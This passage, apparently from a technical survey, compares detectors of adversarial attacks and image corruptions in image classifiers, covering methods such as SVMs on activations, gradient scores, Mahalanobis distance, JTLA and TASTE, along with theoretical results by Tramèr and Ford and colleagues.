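Testing on held-out images is essential because there are so many features. The network made only 475 mistakes on clean images, so the balanced set for the first row had 950 examples. With 2,058 features, a linear boundary can almost always separate 950 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

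MSP's AUROC of 0.999 on PGD is odd. Gorbett and Blanchard report an average top probability of nearly 100% on PGD images, compared with 80% on correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 86% on those from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version with small images. If low MSP signals an anomaly, as it usually does, the AUROC on PGD should be far below 0.5. MSP reached 0.99 or higher on all three datasets, which makes sense only if Gorbett and Blanchard reversed the rule for this attack. They don't state which direction they used, so the MSP column can't be read as the performance of one detector with one fixed rule.

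The joint SVM had the same difficulty. Its overall AUROC was high, but Gorbett and Blanchard found that it missed the PGD images. A linear score can only rise or fall steadily as the top probability increases. The other kinds of failure had lower top probabilities than the normal images, so the joint SVM probably learned to classify images with low top probabilities as failures. An SVM trained on PGD alone separated those images almost perfectly, so its inputs contained enough information to detect them, but one linear boundary could not detect every kind of failure.

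Gorbett and Blanchard suggest a separate detector for PGD. A system could run both detectors and flag an image if either one does. But if each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the pair could wrongly flag up to 10%.

The activations do add something to confidence. Among failures with a top probability above 0.99999, excluding PGD, MSP scored 0.513 and the SVM 0.922.

The SVM also scored a perfect 1.000 on misclassified images from ImageNet-C. As with DisCoPatch, part of this score may come from differences in how the clean and corrupted images were prepared.

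### Shift and error in the same comparison

Comparing misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones mixes distribution shift with classification error, as BROAD's version of error detection does. An SVM could score well by responding only to blur and noise, or only to signs of a mistake. An SVM that responded only to blur and noise would raise false alarms on every foggy image that the classifier still classifies correctly.

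In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, Gorbett and Blanchard used correctly classified corrupted images as the normal group. The SVM's AUROC was lowest, at 0.956, when the anomalies were misclassified corrupted images. MSP scored about 0.8 in this experiment. Because both groups were corrupted, the SVM couldn't succeed by detecting corruption alone, but it could still have relied partly on severity, since strong corruptions cause more mistakes than mild ones.

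This result comes from a detector trained for the new comparison. The original SVM was trained with only clean images as normal, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms that SVM would raise on corrupted images that the classifier classifies correctly.

### Leaving one kind of failure out

Gorbett and Blanchard also trained the SVM on three kinds of failure and tested it on a fourth. The table compares the results with MSP, which needs no training. The "in training" value for clean mistakes comes from the main experiment, because the paper doesn't report one for this experiment.

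| Kind left out | AUROC when in training | AUROC when left out | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.822 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.945 |
| House numbers | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Clean mistakes | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.930 |

The drop is much larger for FGSM than for corruptions. Without FGSM, the SVM's training set contained no attacks, only corruptions, house numbers and ordinary mistakes. Training on these was of limited use for attacked images.

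The raw scores overstate the SVM's advantage over MSP. The SVM did no better than MSP on unseen FGSM images, was barely ahead on unseen corruptions, and was clearly worse on ordinary mistakes. Except on house numbers, most of its advantage in the main experiment therefore depended on having been trained on the kind of failure being tested.

An SVM trained to tell misclassified FGSM images from misclassified corrupted ones reached an AUROC of 0.981, so the two kinds of failure produce different activation patterns. A boundary that separates one kind from normal images may therefore not separate the other.

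Gorbett and Blanchard included PGD, although it was the harder test. They acknowledge that an attack aimed at the penultimate-layer activations would probably defeat the detector. An existing attack of this kind changes an image until its activations resemble those of a chosen normal image.

Training the classifier itself on unfamiliar images can also make corruptions slightly easier to detect but adversarial perturbations harder. Gorbett and Blanchard tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees images of other objects. Confidence then detected corruptions with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.945 for MSP on the ordinary network. On L2 Carlini-Wagner images, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.982 for MSP on the ordinary network.

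### A detector trained on gradients

Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, used gradients instead of activations. Their idea is that a network would need larger changes to its weights to represent an unfamiliar image. Since the correct label is unknown when the detector is in use, they compute the loss for an artificial label that marks every class as present. For N classes, this loss is

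J = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(zᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

One backward pass computes the gradient of J with respect to each set of weights and biases in the network. The method records the squared length of each gradient, so each image gets a list with one number per set. A small network with 40 hidden units then learns to distinguish the lists for normal images from those for anomalous ones.

For the weights of the last layer, the squared length follows directly from z = Wa + b:

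‖∇_W J‖² = (1/N²) · Σᵢ (1 − σ(zᵢ))² · ‖a‖²

The number therefore depends on both the logits and the length of the feature vector. In the earlier PGD example, the logits were 4, 2 and 1 before the attack and 1, 6 and 1 after it. The sum in the formula rises from 0.087 to 0.145, because the fall in the first logit increases it more than the rise in the second reduces it. If the feature vector keeps its length, the attacked image has the larger gradient, although its MSP and energy scores make it look more normal.

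The next table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each detector was trained either on the kind of image it was tested on or only on BIM.

| Test images | Gradients, same kind | Gradients, BIM only | Mahalanobis, same kind | Mahalanobis, BIM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.935 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.867 |
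| AutoAttack | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.857 |
| Photographic negatives | 0.902 | 0.605 | 0.844 | 0.706 |

The gradient detector trained on BIM also worked well on the other gradient-based attacks. But the model still classified 27% of the images correctly under PGD, compared with only 0.06% under AutoAttack with the same budget, so PGD was probably badly tuned.

The paper lists the method in the last row as a "semantic attack", but it turns a photograph into its negative without using the classifier's gradients. This makes it closer to a corruption than to an adversarial perturbation, and the network still classified 66% of the negatives correctly. Training the gradient detector on BIM was little help in detecting them. Its score fell to 0.605, and training on PGD gave almost the same result.

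Lee, Lehman and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on corruptions. They report detection accuracy, the share of images sorted correctly, which would be about 50% with guessing. On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient detector's average accuracy ranged from 98.5% to 99.9% across the 19 corruptions, and the Mahalanobis detector's ranged from 83.7% to 97.7%.

These scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise corruption. On brightness, the gradient detector scored 98.5% at the mildest severity and 98.6% at the strongest, and the Mahalanobis detector's scores varied just as little. A detector that responds to brightening should do better as the brightening increases. Both detectors may instead have responded to some difference in how the clean and corrupted images were stored or processed.

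### Traffic signs in bad conditions

The same study used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images with 12 kinds of difficult conditions, such as rain, haze, a dirty lens and video compression errors, at five levels of severity. Accuracy on this dataset depends strongly on severity. Each cell gives the accuracy at level 1 and then at level 5.

| Condition | Gradient detector | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
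| Haze | 89.6% → 98.8% | 70.4% → 100.0% |
| Rain | 93.8% → 97.8% | 74.8% → 96.6% |
| Snow | 56.2% → 91.8% | 51.4% → 99.3% |
| Exposure | 80.0% → 99.5% | 70.5% → 100.0% |
| Dirty lens | 50.5% → 94.5% | 53.4% → 95.3% |
| Noise | 50.2% → 87.7% | 53.7% → 75.6% |
| Shadow | 56.5% → 72.1% | 62.4% → 63.3% |
| Compression errors | 72.1% → 84.3% | 56.2% → 56.1% |

At level 1, the gradient detector was no better than guessing at detecting a dirty lens or noise, even after training on examples. A mild corruption may hardly change the recorded numbers, in which case training can't help. Missing the corruption does no harm if the classifier still reads the sign correctly, but these results don't separate correct answers from mistakes.

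Which detector is better also depends on severity. On snow, the gradient detector was better than the other detector at level 1 and much worse at level 5. Averaged over all levels, it was significantly better on 10 of the 12 conditions, with no significant difference on exposure and snow.

### Attacked images as stand-ins for unknown objects

Engineers rarely have examples of the unknown objects that will appear in front of a camera, but they can attack as many known images as they like. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) uses attacked images to train a detector of unknown objects for networks that locate objects in a picture. It attacks the training images with FGSM, then trains a small network to distinguish the clean images from the attacked ones using the activations inside each predicted box. The tests measured whether this small network could flag objects of unknown classes,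 none of which had appeared in its training.

The activations came from four layers that each have a residual connection and are followed by batch normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, which helps preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation uses averages from the training data, so it can produce unusually large values for unfamiliar images. In one test these four layers gave an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.899 for all 60 convolutional layers and 0.730 for random sets of 16 others.

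The table shows AUROCs for an object detector built on a ResNet-50. Its known objects came from PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) or BDD100K (driving scenes). The unknown objects came from OpenImages or COCO.

| Known and unknown objects | MSP | Energy | KNN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.923 |
| PASCAL-VOC, COCO | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.803 |
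| BDD100K, OpenImages | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.884 | 0.946 |
| BDD100K, COCO | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.890 |

SAFE was best in three of the four tests, so a detector trained on attacks can also detect a quite different kind of anomaly. In the second test, its AUROC was worse than MSP's, but its FPR95 was lower than KNN's (47% against 55%).

If the training attack's strength, ε, is too small, the network can't distinguish attacked features from clean ones, and if it is too large, the attack destroys too much of the image. Wilson and colleagues found that values from 4 to 8 worked well on all the datasets, but they identified this range using the same unknown objects they report results on. They didn't test SAFE on attacked or corrupted images, so it is unknown whether it would detect a different attack or a foggy scene.

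### Fitting the detector to normal images only

The alternative is to model normal activations and flag anything that doesn't fit. *DAAIN* (von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues, 2021) did this for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. It stacked the activations of all layers into one block and sampled it at up to 1,784 fixed positions, chosen at random but evenly spaced. Keeping the positions secret is meant to make the detector harder to attack, but the experiments include no attack on the detector.

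A normalising flow, a network that can run in both directions, then turns these activations x into numbers z that should follow a Gaussian. It learns from clean images by maximising

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around x. Anomalous images did not reliably get lower densities, so the detector does not rely on density and compares each component of z with a histogram of its normal values. Across all tested changes, histograms gave an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for Euclidean distance and 0.57 for Mahalanobis distance. The choice of method thus depended partly on results for anomalies, even though the training data contained none.

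| Change to the street scene | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fog | 1.000 |
| Upside-down image | 1.000 |
| Frost | 0.850 |
| Colour changes | 0.667 |
| FGSM, one step, ε = 0.02 | 0.848 |
| FGSM, repeated, no target, ε = 0.01 | 0.574 |
| FGSM, repeated, target "person", ε = 0.01 | 0.517 |

DAAIN detected fog almost perfectly but was close to guessing on the repeated attacks. The difference in harm was much smaller, with per-pixel success rates of 85% for fog and 73% for the repeated attack without a target. The one-step attack was easier to detect, perhaps because its budget was twice as large. The MSP baseline is too weak to be informative because it uses only the most confident pixel in the scene, and even a badly degraded street scene may contain a very confident one.

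JTLA, by Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, also needs only normal images. At each layer it finds the image's k nearest neighbours among labelled normal images and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts kᵢ with the shares πᵢ that are typical of images with the same predicted class:

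T = Σᵢ kᵢ log( kᵢ / (k πᵢ) )

Suppose the neighbours of images labelled "truck" are usually 80% trucks, 10% dogs and 10% other things. An image with 8 trucks, 1 dog and 1 other neighbour gets T = 0. A dog image attacked so that it is labelled "truck", with 2 trucks, 7 dogs and 1 other neighbour, gets T = 10.8. JTLA turns each T into a p-value, the share of normal images with a T at least as large, and combines the p-values across layers.

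The final score depends on what the engineer expects. If q(c) is the combined p-value for class c and ĉ is the predicted class, the two scores are

attack score = log( max over c ≠ ĉ of q(c) / q(ĉ) )

OOD score = −log q(ĉ)

The attack score is high when an image is unusual for its predicted class but typical of another. If q(ĉ) is 0.001 and the highest q for any other class is 0.5, the attack score is 6.2. Thick fog might make an image unusual for every class. With q(ĉ) unchanged and a highest q of 0.002 for any other class, the attack score falls to 0.7, while the OOD score is 6.9 in both cases. Someone who chooses the attack score could therefore miss the fog, even though the detector was trained without any anomalies.

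Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with five other detectors on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers. JTLA did best in almost all the attack experiments, even though the Mahalanobis and LID detectors had been trained on attacked images. One attack was designed to mislead detectors that count neighbours, by moving an image's activations towards those of another class at every layer. The experiments did not include fog, blur or other common corruptions.

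On images of unfamiliar objects, JTLA beat the two other detectors trained only on normal images, but not the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on anomalies. To make the comparison fairer, Raghuram and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector on half of the unfamiliar classes and tested it on the other half. But both halves came from the same dataset, so a detector that had learned what some house numbers look like would probably recognise the rest.

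## Theoretical arguments about what can be detected

The experiments compare particular detectors on particular networks, so they can't show whether a weakness comes from the detector or from the problem itself. Mathematical arguments can be more general, but they rest on assumptions that real networks and natural image corruptions only partly meet.

### Noise and the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors on noisy images and on adversarial images have the same cause. Both kinds of image lie in the classifier's error set, the set of all inputs that it mislabels. Noise tests measure how often randomly changed images fall in that set, while adversarial tests measure how close the set is to a clean image.

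Suppose the edge of the error set is flat near a correctly classified image and lies at distance d from it. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds d, so

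d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A Gaussian number falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. For an image with n pixel values, the full noise vector typically has length σ√n, which grows with the size of the image.

| Input | n | Typical noise length | Distance to nearest error | Ratio |
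|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| ImageNet image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

A classifier that correctly labels 99% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph would therefore still misclassify some image about 167 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. This formula contains the same square root that Fawzi and colleagues found, but it also includes the error rate, so researchers can check it against measured errors.

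Ford and colleagues did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

The formula can mislead when applied to one wrong class at a time. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network classify the image as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, from which the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at 0.024.

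A second result holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary gives this maximum distance. For the median to reach 0.5 when σ = 0.1, the classifier can mislabel at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies. The theorem applies to images that already contain noise, so it does not limit how far a clean image can be from an error.

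Neither result extends to corruptions in general. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast change. On handwritten digits, a network trained against attacks resisted small perturbations but did no better on noise, because it violates the assumption of linearity.

Even the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C differs somewhat from the noise in the theorem, because the published files are JPEG-compressed. At the highest severity, one network trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of images when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files.

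### What the distances imply for detectors

Noise changes pixel values far more than the smallest adversarial perturbation does. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation of length 0.23 spread evenly over an ImageNet image would change each value by 0.15 of a step, which is too little for an 8-bit file to record. A perturbation of the same length could instead change about 3,500 of the image's 150,528 values by one step each. A detector that estimates an image's noise level from its pixels would easily flag the noisy image but would have very little evidence for flagging the attacked one.

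Noise isn't necessarily easier to detect from activations. In the one direction that changes the predicted class, this noise typically moves the image by 0.1, while the attack moves it by at least 0.23. If the decision boundary is flat, the attack therefore has a larger effect than the noise on the logits that decide the class, even though the attack is much smaller overall. Whether a confidence-based score then rises or falls depends on whether the attack stops at the boundary, as DeepFool does, or continues past it, as PGD does.

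The flat-boundary model also can't explain the results on severe noise. Under this model, noise pushes an image towards the boundary as often as away from it, so it can't make a classifier wrong more than half the time. But a ResNet-50 misclassified far more than half of the images with severe Gaussian noise in BROAD, and the energy score detected these images easily. Noise that strong must change the activations systematically, in a way that a linear model around the clean image leaves out.

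Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through image space. In these slices, an error caused by noise and an error found by PGD lay in the same connected region, and the PGD error differed only in being closer to the clean image. A detector can't use that difference because it doesn't have the clean image. But a slice can miss differences in other dimensions. Gorbett and Blanchard's SVM, for instance, could distinguish misclassified FGSM images from misclassified corrupted ones, although their corruptions included much more than noise.

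*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compares ordinary and adversarial errors on a controlled visual task in which the true boundary between the classes is known. Ordinary test errors tended to lie close to this boundary, on images that are also harder for people, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes.

Restricting attacks to the data manifold, the surface on which the task's real images lie, reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Most of the attacks therefore worked by leaving the manifold, which a distance-based detector could in principle detect. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary and resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images, so it would be hard to flag them without also flagging difficult normal images.

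### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is closely linked to classifying the attacked image correctly, although people often assume that detection is easier. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also refuse to answer. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every changed image within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. Refusing the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by refusing everything.

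Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's label for that image. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an accepted image, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, so by the triangle inequality it is at most ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of x′ is correct.

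A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. A clean dog image is at 0 and ε is 8. The detector labels points from −3 to 3 "dog", rejects all other points out to a distance of 8, and labels points from 9 upwards "cat". If an attacker moves the image to 4, the detector rejects it and the search covers 0 to 8, where every accepted point is labeled "dog". If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10, which includes points labeled "dog" and points labeled "cat", so the classifier may give the wrong answer.

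The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies of each bit but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If it accepted a wrongly labelled image at distance ε from the original, the point halfway between them would need both the wrong label and the right one. The detector loses some accuracy on clean images because it also rejects those on which the classifier isn't robust.

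The main limitation is the search in step 2. No practical method can check every image within ε/2 when the detector is a neural network, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for attacks that no efficient classifier can resist. Tramèr still considers the result informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but far less on attacked test images. This is evidence about current methods, so it doesn't prove that more computation can't help.

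*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses ideas from cryptography to study how mitigating attacks relates to detecting them. A later version of that work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), describes a way to turn a defence that answers correctly under attack into a detector, by flagging inputs on which its answer differs from the classifier's. Such a disagreement reveals an error in classification but not in tasks where a model generates its output, and there the two kinds of defence can differ more.

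### Testing published claims against the theorem

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the results reported for 14 detectors were plausible. The check estimates how often a detector succeeds under attack by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. For JTLA, the detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with an L2 budget of 4, which gives a success rate of at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier can reach 56% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 2, but the best classifier known at the time reached 10%.

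The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues has a success rate of at least 81% at an L∞ budget of 20/255, which similarly implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best known classifier reached 59% at that smaller budget. Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a more robust classifier than any known. Attackers who took the detector into account have defeated many published detectors.

This check treats a detector's results on the tested attacks as if they held for every possible attack. The 81% may be accurate for the attacks Lee and colleagues used, but it is not a credible measure of robustness to all attacks of that size.

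Results with mathematical guarantees matched the theorem well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. Results given only as an AUROC can't be checked this way, because an AUROC does not give the rates of false alarms and missed attacks at any one threshold.

### Why the theorem does not cover corruptions

The theorem requires a true distance between images and a detector that works on every image within that distance. A fixed set of corruptions, such as the 75 in ImageNet-C, provides neither. Starting from a foggy image, step 2 would have to recover the clean photograph, but none of the corruptions removes fog. The search might also find an image outside the 75 corrupted versions of the original, and good results on those 75 would not guarantee that the detector labels this image correctly.

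Tramèr notes a similar problem with adversarial patches, which change one connected area of an image. If a patch's size is the number of connected pixels it changes, this measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one slightly larger patch.

Corruption tests also measure average performance, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case.

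A corruption can be easy to detect even when it makes classification impossible. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fog is so thick that it turns every photograph into the same plain grey image. A detector can detect every foggy photograph by rejecting plain grey images, but no classifier can determine whether the original showed a dog or a cat.

Under the conditions of the theorem, the grey image can't be within ε/2 of both a dog photograph and a cat photograph. If it were, the two photographs would be within ε of each other, and no detector could be robust on both. It would have to label the cat photograph "cat" to be robust on the cat, but refuse that same photograph or label it "dog" to be robust on the dog.

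### Shifts along the classifier's sensitivity

TASTE, the detector by Kozyra and Reinert, is based on an identity that describes which shifts affect its score. Let p be the probability density of normal images and f a smooth output of the classifier, such as the probability of one class. For each image x, the detector computes

A(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel value. A separate image-generating model estimates ∇log p, which points towards more typical images. Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f.

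Multiplying A by p gives ∇·(p∇f), the divergence of the vector field p∇f. The integral of a divergence over the whole space is zero if the field fades quickly enough at large distances, so the average of A over normal images is zero.

Now suppose the test images have density q, and let r = q/p. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the field to r:

E_q[A] = ∫ r ∇·(p∇f) dx = −∫ p ∇f · ∇r dx

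Since ∇r = r∇log r and rp = q, this becomes

E_q[A] = −E_q[ ∇f · ∇log(q/p) ]

The vector ∇log(q/p) points towards images that are more common in the test set than in the training data. Its dot product with ∇f measures only the part of the shift in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. The average dot product is therefore zero for even a large shift perpendicular to ∇f, but it can be large for a small shift along ∇f.

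The identity is easy to compute for a Gaussian. Let p be a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and let q be the same Gaussian shifted by a vector m. Then ∇log(q/p) equals m everywhere. If the correct output is f(x) = x₂ − x₁, its gradient is (−1, 1) and the average of A is m₁ − m₂. The table gives this average and the change in the average log-likelihood, log p, for four shifts of length 10.

| Shift m | Average of A | Change in average log-likelihood |
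|---|---|---|
| (7.1, 7.1) | 0 | −50 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | −50 |
| (7.1, −7.1) | 14.1 | −50 |
| (−7.1, 7.1) | −14.1 | −50 |

The log-likelihood falls by the same amount under each shift, so it measures how far the data have moved but not whether the move matters for the task. The average of A is zero for the first shift, which adds the same number to x₁ and x₂ and leaves their difference unchanged.

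### Two controlled tests

Kozyra and Reinert tested this prediction on a small neural network trained to compute x₂ − x₁. They shifted the test data by 10 in many directions, using 1,000 points per direction. The network's error and the size of TASTE's signal peaked in the same directions, along the line through (1, −1), while the log-likelihood stayed nearly constant. The conditions were ideal because the researchers knew p exactly and the task had one sensitive direction.

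The other test used handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide and placed on a 64-pixel canvas so that moving it would not cut anything off. The researchers compared translations with rotations of up to 90 degrees. Translations changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the signal, while rotations lowered accuracy and raised the signal. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish between the two kinds of change.

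The classifier in this test averages its final feature maps over all positions, which makes it largely insensitive to translation. TASTE's lack of response to translated digits is therefore correct for error detection but would count as a failure in shift detection.

### From averages to single images

The identity and both controlled tests concern averages over many images, which can hide shifts in individual images. If half the images move by (7.1, −7.1) and the other half by (−7.1, 7.1), the two halves' averages of 14.1 and −14.1 cancel, even though every image has moved in a direction that matters.

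Judging a group of images is also easier than judging one, because a group provides much more evidence. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a statistical test that flagged, with high confidence, groups of 10 to 100 inputs containing adversarial examples.

The identity also assumes that f is smooth and that ∇log p is known. On photographs, TASTE uses the probability of the class the network predicts. This output has a kink wherever the prediction changes, which is where a successful attack crosses a boundary. The estimate of ∇log p also contains errors. Subtracting the average score of training images removes the effect of these errors on normal data, but Kozyra and Reinert note that some bias can remain once the data shift.

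TASTE detects strong attacks well, as the identity suggests it should, because an attack follows the classifier's gradient. On CIFAR-10, however, it scores below 0.5 on the weakest attacks. Kozyra and Reinert tested the method without the classifier's sensitivity, ∇f, using only the length of ∇log p. The AUROC on attacks fell from 0.614 to 0.534, but on CIFAR-10-C it rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.636. Information about the classifier therefore helped with attacks but not with corruptions, which can be visible in the image alone.

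### Safe and unsafe corruptions

A change can affect the classifier's answer without affecting the correct one. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measured the second kind of effect. They call a change unsafe if it alters the correct label, and estimate the risk of this from the direction of the change. For a clean image x and a change δ, their measure, projected displacement, is

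PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(δ · (x̃ − x), 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖²)

Here x̃ ranges over training images from other classes, and the ImageNet experiments use 50 representatives of each class. A change that moves x halfway towards one of these images scores at least 1.

Changes of the same size can have very different scores on this measure. Suppose the nearest of these images is at distance 100. A change of length 38.8 directly toward it scores about 0.78. Gaussian noise of the same length has σ = 0.1, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 in any one direction. Even the highest score over all 49,950 directions would usually be below 0.01.

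Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 types of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise and blur tended to get low values even when they changed the pixels a lot, and people could still recognise what the photographs showed. Severe weather and digital changes such as contrast got high values because they tend to remove most of the useful content. The corruptions did not include rotations or translations.

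Computing projected displacement requires the clean image, so it can't serve as a detector. It doesn't depend on any classifier either, so a classifier can still misclassify an image with a low value, as happens with BROAD's severe noise. Attacks can also succeed with low values. When Muthukumar and colleagues limited the projected displacement of attacks at 16/255, the accuracy of the most robust classifier they tested rose only from 25% to 32%.

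The measure is still relevant to the dispute over which images a detector should flag. If a corruption has a low value on this measure, the photograph probably still shows enough to identify the object, and a better classifier might make the alarm unnecessary. If fog or a loss of contrast has hidden the object, a better classifier can't recover it, and an alarm is the only useful response.

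## Measurements inside the network that explain the results

A detector's AUROC shows that it fails on an attack or a corruption, but not why. Researchers have looked for reasons in the activations. Some only compared activations across different kinds of image, which gives correlations. Others changed something, such as the terms in a score, part of an image or the training data, and measured the effect. Those interventions are better evidence of a cause, but in none of the ones below did researchers measure how well a detector flags both corruptions and attacks.

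### Directions in which training images hardly vary

The Mahalanobis distance (MDS) divides by variance, which is why the narrow axis counted for so much in the earlier two-variance example. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether narrow axes matter in a real network. They took the 512 penultimate activations of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found the principal components, the axes of the covariance matrix, ordered from most variance to least. The first nine explained about 70% of the variance. They then computed the distance from only a chosen set S of components:

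d²(S) = Σ lⱼ²/λⱼ, summed over the components j in S

As before, lⱼ is the image's displacement along axis j, and λⱼ is the variance of the training images along that axis. The anomalies were photographs of house numbers.

| Components kept | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10th to 512th | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The 503 narrower components are nearly useless for classification but detect house numbers as well as the full distance does. Nine components may be enough for classification because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. The two columns use slightly different components because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means for detection but not for classification. This hardly matters, since detection with the 10th to 512th components also reached 0.939 without the subtraction.

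The attack experiments used the multi-layer version of MDS, trained on examples of each attack. They compared it with the distance to a single Gaussian that ignores the classes, first with all components and then without the first nine. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet.

| Distance | CIFAR-10, BIM | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, BIM | CIFAR-100, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MDS | 0.996 | 0.914 | 0.967 | 0.853 |
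| One Gaussian for all classes | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.977 | 0.735 |
| The same without the first nine components | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.977 | 0.735 |

Removing the nine widest components made almost no difference on any attack. These results don't show that the narrow components detect attacks better than the wide ones, because no test used the nine widest alone. Class information also mattered in one case, DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.12.

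Kamoi and Kobayashi used the data split of Lee and colleagues, who introduced MDS, and they state that images with random noise counted as in-distribution. Both groups' high AUROCs for detecting attacks therefore seem to come from detectors trained to accept one kind of corruption.

Narrow directions can explain why MDS detects PGD on a ResNet-50 even though the same images get normal logit-based scores. Moving along these directions greatly increases the Mahalanobis distance but has little effect on the class. If this explanation is right, combining MDS with confidence should work well, since they use different information. It did for unfamiliar datasets, where adding ODIN raised the score of a CIFAR-10 detector tuned on house numbers from 0.861 to 0.984 on a set of scenes. But for attacks, adding ODIN made the detector less reliable on kinds it hadn't been trained on.

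MDS is no better than guessing on DeepFool images from ImageNet, possibly because the small perturbations do not move the activations far enough along any axis. Narrow directions do not explain this result.

### Small activations for unfamiliar images

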